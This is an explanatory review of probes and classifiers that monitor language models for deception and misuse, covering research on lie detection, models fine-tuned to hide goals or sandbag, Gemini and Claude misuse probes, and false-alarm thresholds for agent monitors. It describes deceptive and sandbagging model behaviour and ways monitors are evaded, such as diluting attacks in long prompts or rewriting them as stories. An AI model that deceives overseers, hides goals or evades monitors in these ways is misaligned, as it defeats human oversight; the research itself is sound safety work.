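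Natarajan and colleagues found signs of this problem on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probe on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. On the part of MASK about known facts, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

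A badly chosen comparison can also make a poor detector look good. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*) tested detectors that read numerical summaries of a model's text instead of its activations. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of deceptive answers when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

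Nearly all ordinary chat is honest, so researchers can label it with little risk of error. Honest replies from the scenarios that tempt the model to deceive are a more relevant comparison, but researchers first have to establish that those replies are honest.

### Different lies and newer models

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie, including lies that a prompt encourages and lies that a model learned in fine-tuning. According to Cooney and colleagues, the detectors were close to chance in many of its settings. Natarajan and colleagues show how much results can vary even for one probe design. They tested it on ten datasets, some from Liars' Bench, and then tried probes trained with instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Five of the datasets gave these AUROCs:

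| Dataset | Original instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The right-hand column is optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they used a single probe for all ten datasets, the average rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two groups, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often fails to detect another. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists possible reasons for such failures: the signal may be easy to mask or spread over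 several directions, the training data may be too narrow, or the probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception.

Results on newer models are mixed. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84.

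The researchers then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, for example by assuming that the user is a woman but denying that they know the user's gender. On these models, the same probe's median balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so much of the error came from the threshold, which had been set on ordinary chat. A probe that read the activations while the model answered "did you lie?" had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, reports an even larger gap between the two measures for one of the contest's baseline probes, which had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 on the same data. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

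More training data and larger probes helped considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, using activations from six layers and, in the larger designs, many tokens. They tested one design on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. But its median over all eight was 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 they got by comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked about its honesty. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) also found that truthfulness probes did worse than asking Claude models to classify their own statements, which gave an average AUROC of 0.82.

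The larger probes had a clearer advantage in detecting sabotage by AI agents. On the largest Qwen model tested, the best one flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model that read the agent's actions, when both had a 1% false alarm rate. The harmless steps came from the same environments, which makes this a fairer test than comparing harmful steps with ordinary chat. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, so the false alarm rate in use could be higher than 1%.

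### Why the labels are uncertain

Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because a false statement can have other explanations.

A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned to react to the name, and this may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead when it feels threatened. To show that the model is trying to mislead Alice, a researcher would need evidence that its behaviour depends on what Alice believes.

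The model may also be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, and it described the agent's posture and expression between lines of dialogue. Under MASK's rules the reply is dishonest, but an author who invents a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

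A third possibility is that the prompt has changed what the model believes. Researchers often ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and label a contradictory answer as a lie, which assumes the model's belief has stayed the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

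Reviews of existing labels suggest that these difficulties are common. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 check their labels against the full record of each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. The new labels are uncertain too, because they had compared GPT-5 with only one person, on about ten examples per category. Cooney and colleagues checked the part of Liars' Bench where a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in neutral wording but wrongly when the user has a harmful aim. Their checking model disagreed with the official answer on 13% of the items labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

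### How wrong labels change the measured error

If 5% of the items labelled honest are really deceptive, a perfect detector flags all of them, and the test counts each one as a false alarm. The detector appears to have a 5% false alarm rate although it made no mistakes, so a test with these labels can't verify that the detector meets a 1% limit.

More generally, let e be the share of honest-labelled items that are deceptive, D the true detection rate and F the true false alarm rate. If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's errors, then

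measured false alarm rate = (1 − e) × F + e × D

With e at 5%, a detector that catches 95% of deception and has a true false alarm rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 5.7%. Researchers can solve the equation for F, the true rate, but they need to know e precisely. If a detector catches all deception and its measured rate is 5%, and e could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, its true rate could be anything from zero to about 2.1%. Collecting more examples with the same labelling method would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't remove the error caused by wrong labels.

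A developer who ignores the problem may do more damage by raising the threshold until the measured rate falls to 1%. Because e × D can't exceed the measured rate, a detector can pass this test with e at 5% only if D is at most 20%, which means it misses at least four out of five deceptive items.

Errors among the items labelled deceptive also lower the measured detection rate. If every disputed label in Cooney and colleagues' check were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to have a 66% detection rate and a 13% false alarm rate, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. This is a worst case, because the model that checked the labels also makes mistakes. The researchers are unsure how much the label errors affected published results.

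Wrong labels can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. If the labels count role-play as lying and the probe flags role-play too, the evaluation counts those errors as correct detections.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to label only whether the model said something it believed to be false, regardless of its intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training data mainly from cases where the transcript alone is enough to tell. For example, an assistant gives a false answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Using another language model's judgement as the reference, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Half the transcripts are labelled honest, so if all the errors were in that half, a perfect detector would still appear to have a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. The labels are therefore barely accurate enough to test a 1%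 limit on false alarms.

A detector of falsehoods will miss a model that misleads people with true statements or leaves out something important. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) challenges the assumption that deception always involves stating a falsehood, and EleutherAI expects omissions and distorted reports to matter more as agents take on longer tasks. Defining deception as stating a falsehood can also include statements that deceive nobody. In one reply that Liars' Bench counts as deceptive, the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Smith and colleagues add that reflexes, role-play and changing beliefs cause similar problems for this definition.

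Researchers can instead take labels from the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes states its plan to deceive. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. A language model that read this reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy of their detectors, 0.82, but this selection guaranteed that the reasoning contained evidence of each lie. Researchers also can't use these labels to test whether a probe detects deception that the model never writes down, which is the main reason for wanting a probe.

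Another approach is to train a known belief into a model and check that it affects other behaviour. The models trained to assume the user's gender had to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. In tests like this, models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained belief 78% of the time. This is better evidence than a denial alone, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular. Researchers can use only beliefs that some method can already reveal, so the test excludes the best-hidden beliefs.

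Researchers can dispute whether a model holds a belief even when the belief passes such checks. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to do badly on maths questions in English, and the model mentioned this aim in its reasoning on 94% of new maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could hardly distinguish the model's false denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. They argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone just asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports their explanation. Both teams could be right if the belief is active only while the model is doing maths. But Hollinsworth's team looked for the explanation after the probe had scored badly, and a probe can't fail a test if researchers reject every label that doesn't match its output.

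The remaining option is to train a detector on simple, well-labelled lies and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Hopkins and colleagues' results are discouraging, although they fine-tuned language models to recognise lies instead of training probes. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but the AUROC on new kinds stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a separate probe for each threat, which requires knowing in advance what kind of deception to expect.

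Cooney and colleagues think that current detectors may help auditors decide where to look, but cannot justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A low score is weak reassurance partly because a model's beliefs can depend on whom it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers, deny doing so, and behave normally with free users. At a 2% false alarm rate, their probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest that, when talking to free users, the model may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal.

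## Google's misuse probes for Gemini: a threshold set by weighted errors

Labeling is less of a problem for misuse probes, because a security expert can judge whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack without knowing what the model believes. Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect such requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google used their findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model while Gemini processes the prompt, so the system can intervene before Gemini answers.

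Misuse is hard to detect in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. Someone who asks Gemini to find security holes in a program may be its author or someone about to break into it. Many everyday coding requests look somewhat similar too, so a threshold low enough to catch most attacks could interrupt a lot of programmers.

### The data

Kramár and colleagues used three kinds of request. Ordinary traffic consists mainly of real chat and coding prompts with personal details removed. Look-alike questions, which the researchers call "hard negatives", are harmless but resemble attacks. One example is a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Attacks include requests for instructions on carrying out an SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database. The requests were short, long or multi-turn, but not every kind appeared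 in all three forms.

| | Short | Long | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | training, threshold, test | test | not used |
| Look-alike questions | training, test | not used | training, test |
| Attacks | training, threshold, test | test | training, test |

The long ordinary prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by surrounding a coding question with the contents of whole software projects, and made long attacks by putting a harmful request before, after or in the middle of the code. The multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious over several messages, while the multi-turn look-alikes develop in the same way but stay harmless. For the test only, the researchers also disguised short attacks with known jailbreaks or had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them as part of a story.

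They deliberately used ordinary prompts unrelated to coding when setting the threshold, while the ordinary prompts in the test were all about coding. The threshold therefore had to work on unfamiliar traffic, as it would in a real product. This makes the test harder than one that randomly splits a single collection of prompts into threshold-setting and test data.

### Weights of 50, 5 and 2

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates:

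weighted error = Σ w_i × error_i / Σ w_i

The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on look-alike questions. Google's researchers chose these weights partly because they almost never want to flag an ordinary request but can accept flagging a look-alike now and then. They also write that "true negatives are very rare", evidently meaning attacks, since nearly all traffic is harmless.

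The weight of 2 should not have affected the threshold, because the data used to set the threshold contained no look-alikes. The rule therefore reduces to minimising 50F + 5M, where F is the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and M is the miss rate on short attacks. The weight of 2 matters only for the overall test error, which the researchers calculate with the same weights and use to rank methods.

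They first gave misses a weight of 1. That weight produced fewer false alarms but miss rates they call extremely high, so they raised it to 5. They published both sets of results, shown here for the probe design they chose for most of their experiments.

| | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary traffic | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, short look-alikes | 6.71% | 2.01% |
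| False alarms, multi-turn look-alikes | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Misses, long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Lowering the weight from 5 to 1 cut false alarms on ordinary traffic by more than two-thirds and roughly doubled the misses on short attacks. The overall test errors, 2.64% at a weight of 5 and 0.88% at 1, can't show which setting is better because each was calculated with its own weights.

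Changing the weight also changed the ranking of the methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to judge requests, had the lowest test error with a miss weight of 5 but only the eighth lowest with a weight of 1. Its error rates were the same in both cases because it gives a yes-or-no answer and has no threshold to adjust. With a weight of 1, one probe missed 92% of long attacks and still had the third-lowest test error. Because a weighted average can hide a very high miss rate on one kind of attack, the separate error rates also matter when choosing a probe.

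Kramár and colleagues checked the error rates that a weight produced and changed it when too many attacks got through, rather than deriving either weight from measured harm. This is a reasonable way to start, but it leaves unclear how many interrupted users they would accept to stop one attack.

### What the weights imply about costs

It is tempting to read 50 and 5 as meaning that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. The weights multiply rates, however, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. With b for the base rate of attacks, minimising the expected cost per request, b × M × C_miss + (1 − b) × F × C_false, gives the same threshold as minimising 5M + 50F if the two terms have the same ratio, which requires

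C_miss / C_false = (5 / 50) × (1 − b) / b

Kramár and colleagues do not publish the share of attacks in Gemini's traffic, so the base rates in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed base rate | False alarms per miss, miss weight 5 | False alarms per miss, miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | about 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |

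If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms under the rule. With the same weights, that ratio would be very different in a product that attracted more attackers, so a company that copies the weights without estimating its own base rate hasn't chosen how many false alarms a miss is worth.

The weights have one meaning that doesn't depend on the base rate. Under the cost rule, the system should act when the odds that a request is an attack exceed C_false / C_miss. Substituting the ratio above gives

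odds of an attack > (50 / 5) × b / (1 − b)

The probe should therefore flag a request when its activations raise the odds of an attack at least tenfold. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a request at the threshold has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack. With the earlier miss weight of 1, the threshold would be a fiftyfold increase in the odds.

At the same assumed base rate, a million requests would include 100 attacks. With the test's error rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. It would still be well worth running by Google's weights, which count each miss as 1,000 false alarms. Its errors would be equivalent to about 15,600 false alarms, compared with 100,000 if Google ran no probe and nearly a million if it flagged every request.

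Whether those weights are right depends on what happens after a flag. Refusing 7,000 requests to stop 91 attacks is hard to justify if many of the attackers could find the same help elsewhere, but having another model check those 7,000 requests is much easier to justify.

### Long prompts

Training probes on very long prompts takes a lot of computing resources because the activations don't fit in the memory of the chips that process them. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the threshold-setting data. The table gives the test errors, with misses given a weight of 5.

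| | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, long ordinary | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
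| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |

Averaging over all tokens dilutes an attack in a long prompt, just as it dilutes a short lie in a long reply. The ordinary linear probe caught 86% of short attacks and less than 1% of long ones, so an attacker could evade it just by pasting in a large amount of code.

On long prompts, the linear probe's weighted error is 50 × 0.005 for false positives plus 5 × 0.9913 for missed attacks, or 5.21. A probe that never flagged anything would have an error of 5 × 1, or 5. By this measure, the linear probe is worse than no probe on long prompts, because it catches almost no attacks and still flags a few harmless prompts.

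An obvious repair is to look for the most suspicious passage instead of averaging the whole prompt. One version keeps a running average of the linear probe's token scores s_j, giving half the weight to the newest token:

A_j = 0.5 × s_j + 0.5 × A_(j−1)

The highest value of A_j becomes the score for the prompt. This reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 1.73%, but the probe flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of the multi-turn look-alikes. A longer prompt contains more passages, so it is more likely that a harmless one will score high by accident. The probe's weighted error on long prompts is about 6.9, which is also worse than using no probe.

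An attention probe learns which tokens to pay attention to and gives them more weight in the average. It did well on short prompts but still missed 87.88% of long attacks. The selected probe applies the same idea to ten tokens at a time. With v_j for the score of token j and α_j for its learned weight, the score of the window that ends at token t is

V_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, summed over the last ten tokens

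The prompt's score is the highest V_t, so text far from the attack can't lower it. A single odd token also has less influence than it would if scored alone. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts, for a weighted error of about 0.8. An attention probe trained on long prompts performed similarly, missing 1.34% of long attacks with 1.17% false alarms, but training it cost 22 times as much.

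Other kinds of distribution shift remained a problem. The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of those rewritten as stories. It missed only 2.41% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, but an attacker who knows about the probe would be unlikely to use only published ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the published rates also come from small samples. Those for multi-turn look-alikes are all multiples of 1/61, so the test apparently had 61 such conversations, and the selected probe's 11.48% corresponds to seven of them.

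The language models Flash and Pro, which read the prompt without access to activations, both had slightly lower test errors than the selected probe, and Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that another version of their probe outperforms all the language models, but its reported test error of 2.50% is lower only than that of the smallest model, Flash Lite (3.71%). The case for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

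### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A company can use a probe and a language model together in a cascade, which needs two thresholds. The system allows requests that the probe scores at or below the lower threshold, flags those at or above the upper one, and lets the language model decide the rest.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a policy that sends every request to the language model. They sort the requests by probe score and work out what would happen if the probe decided some of them, passing those at the bottom of the ranking and flagging those at the top. For the k lowest-scoring requests, the change in error is

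Σ (error if the probe passes request i − error if the language model decides it)

The same formula applies to the top of the ranking, with "flags" in place of "passes". The researchers then move requests from the language model to the probe, always from whichever end of the ranking adds less error per call saved. Each step gives a pair of thresholds with a known cost and error, so the operator can pick the pair that fits the budget.

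The sum can be negative because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong, so a cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts. A cascade with Flash as the second judge had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, which is plausible because Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of short attacks.

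The size of the improvement is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap, and because the researchers compared cascades by varying the thresholds on the test data, which may make the best one look slightly better than it is. They also give two figures for the share of requests that the best cascade sends to Flash, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Either share makes the cascade much cheaper than a language model alone, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

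An operator with a fixed budget could spend exactly that amount by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues warn that this may be unwise for detecting misuse, because an attacker could repeat a request until the more lenient pair applied. The policy with the lowest error never requires random switching.

### A monitor with prices in dollars

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) makes the costs of errors explicit by stating them in dollars for an imaginary customer-service system. A language model drafts replies and occasionally addresses one to the wrong person. A monitor uses SAE features that respond to names to flag drafts, and a senior employee checks every flagged draft. Munigety assumed that a wrong reply costs $50 if it reaches the customer, that checking a correct draft costs $0.42 (about 30 seconds of work at $50 an hour), and that 2% of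 drafts are wrong.

By the cost rule, the employee should check a draft when its chance of being wrong exceeds

0.42 / (0.42 + 50) ≈ 0.8%

Because 2% of drafts are wrong, checking all of them costs less than checking none, at about $412 per 1,000 drafts compared with $1,000. Munigety's best monitor, a single SAE threshold with a 99% detection rate and almost no false alarms, costs $8.96 per 1,000 drafts.

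Munigety reports a saving of 99.1%, but compares the monitor only with having no checks. Compared with checking everything, the saving is about 98%. The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewing drafts that are wrong. Including the roughly 20 correct alarms, at $0.42 each, would nearly double the monitor's cost, to about $17. Neither correction affects the decision to use the monitor, but the second would matter in a business where wrong drafts were common or reviews were slow.

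Munigety then varied the error rate and compared four ways of flagging drafts: the SAE feature alone, a hand-written rule that parses the sentence, both together, or either one. The SAE feature alone was cheapest when between 0.5% and 10% of drafts were wrong. At 20%, it became cheapest to flag a draft if either the feature or the rule objected. The cost formula explains the switch:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Saved by one more point of detection, per 1,000 drafts | Lost to one more point of false alarms, per 1,000 drafts |
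|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.50 | $4.18 |
| 2% | $10.00 | $4.12 |
| 20% | $100.00 | $3.36 |

When errors are common, a small gain in detection outweighs many unnecessary checks. If misses are more harmful, that should also favour flagging when either signal indicates an error. Munigety concludes that requiring both signals is best when misses are far worse than false alarms, but this seems backwards, because adding a second requirement at any given SAE threshold can only lower the detection rate.

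The monitor's low cost does not show that it would work in a real business. The experiment used GPT-2 small, which completed all of its ordinary test sentences correctly, so there were no real mistakes to catch. Munigety tested individual features by comparing sentences in which a name was the right answer with sentences that did not contain the name. Telling these apart is easier than noticing that a model has picked the wrong one of two people in the same message.

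If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms under Google's rule, compared with about 119 in Munigety's customer-service system. Yet Google's rule gives the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, whereas Munigety's prices give the miss rate 2.4 times the weight of the false-alarm rate. Google's rule gives the miss rate less relative weight only because wrong drafts are 200 times as common in the customer-service example as attacks are in Google's.

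### Anthropic's probes and a fixed false alarm rate

Another way to set a threshold is to decide first how many false alarms are acceptable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for the classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most of their comparisons, they set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. Kramár and colleagues also tried firm limits on false alarms but dropped them, because a method's result could jump when its false alarms crossed the limit.

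The final system is a cascade built around a linear probe, which reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, made by fine-tuning the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, both on a log-odds scale:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

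Probes that score a reply as it is generated stop it after a single high score, so they have the same weakness as probes that score a long prompt by its worst passage. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training and by penalising confident alarms on harmless text especially heavily. Each change lowered the share of attacks that succeeded at a fixed refusal rate, and combining them worked best.

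The researchers ran the final system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of what the probe flags. Without it, the system would refuse about 5.5% of queries, which users would not tolerate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

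The same summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.7% for Google's selected probe, which worked alone on coding prompts. Claude's probe also had trouble with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

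The results also show how well a threshold chosen on public data can carry over to real use. Two earlier systems with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Refusing too little is more convenient than refusing too much, but a company that wanted exactly 0.1% would probably have missed attacks it could have caught within that limit.

Anthropic has no comparable miss rate from real traffic, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. One success in 198,000 attempts isn't a miss rate, because many attempts were variations on failed ideas and a single working method can be reused.

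A probe also has to catch requests that the model wouldn't have refused anyway. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues left out those that the model had refused. Kramár and colleagues checked that Gemini's answer was harmful for the attacks rewritten as stories, but not for the other attacks, so some of those that their probe caught may never have been dangerous. The omission could matter, since *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors reading a model's activations did no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate.

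Anthropic has since accepted many more false alarms where it considers a miss more dangerous, though it doesn't say whether the classifiers involved are probes. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. For cybersecurity, it widened its "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. False alarms in biology are now less harmful, because a flagged query goes to a less capable model and the user still gets an answer. *Claude Fable 5* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to switch models in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct alarms and counts whole sessions, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

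Users still complained, including an immunologist who had triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced the biology switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic could have achieved a similar reduction by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then have missed more dangerous requests. Instead, it rewrote the rules that define harmless biology and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally reacts to dangerous requests but published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination between harmless and dangerous requests and how much from letting more of both through.

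## Alarms for AI agents: how much evidence a false alarm limit needs

Google counted false alarms per request, while Anthropic's 5% figure for Claude Fable 5 was per session. This choice matters a lot for agents, language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, browsing websites and sending emails. A monitor may check every action, and a single false alarm can stop the whole task.

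Suppose the monitor flags each harmless step with probability p, independently of the other steps. It stays silent on one step with probability 1 − p and on all n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one false alarm during the task is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| False alarm rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
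| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The 5% row comes from *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), which examines whether probes that do well in tests can serve as alarms for agents. Twenty-step tasks are not unusual, since runs in the four agent benchmarks used in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averaged between about 9 and 36 steps. At 36 steps, a 5% false alarm rate per step would interrupt 84% of harmless tasks. A monitor would need a rate of about 0.5% per step to interrupt only 5% of harmless ten-step tasks.

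Steps in a real task are rarely independent, because they share a subject and a history. A harmless task that involves passwords may look suspicious at every step. The false alarm rate per task equals the rate per step if the same few tasks set off the alarm at every step, and rises to n × p if no task sets it off more than once. With ten steps and a 5% rate per step, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so an operator has to measure it on whole tasks.

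### What counts as one case

To do this, an operator can score each task by its highest-scoring step. The alarm goes off during a task exactly when this maximum passes the threshold, so a threshold chosen from the maxima of harmless tasks limits false alarms per task, however the steps are related. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts alarms this way over a model's whole output, and *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does so over an agent's whole run.

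Sadhuka's team also tested a more naive rule on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. After each step, a language model estimated the probability that the agent would succeed, and the rule stopped the run if the estimate fell below 40%. The rule stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded, although an operator might expect it to stop at most 40% of them. Even accurate probabilities would not have guaranteed the 40% limit, because a probability of success is not a false alarm rate and the rule had several chances to stop each run.

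The operator still has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Gao had to decide this for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Gao ran each scenario ten times and treated the ten attempts as one case, as a company might if its agent could retry a task. A false alarm on any safe attempt then counts against the monitor, and an alarm on any unsafe attempt counts as a detection.

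Gao later repeated the analysis with fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. With false alarms limited to 5%, a monitor that read only the text detected 36% of the cases with an unsafe attempt when each case had one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. When Gao used one attempt per case and varied which of the ten was used, detection at a 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%. Some of this variation is due to small samples, but a researcher who chose the unit after seeing such results could report almost any detection rate. Researchers therefore have to choose the unit before they see the results, and it should match how the company will run the agent.

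### The minimum number of harmless cases

Choosing the threshold that 5% of a sample of harmless cases exceed does not reliably keep the true false alarm rate below 5%. If the sample happens to contain unusually few high scores, the threshold will be too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this procedure on 1,000 data sets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false alarm rate below 5%.

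A guarantee needs a safety margin, and a margin needs a minimum amount of data. Let α be the highest acceptable false alarm rate and 1 − δ the required confidence. Suppose an operator has n independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, so that none of them triggers an alarm. Let t be the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold breaks the limit only if it is lower than t, which requires every one of the n scores to be lower than t. Each score is below t with probability 1 − α, so the probability that they all are is (1 − α)^n. The operator needs

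(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, because log(1 − α) is negative:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False alarm limit | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

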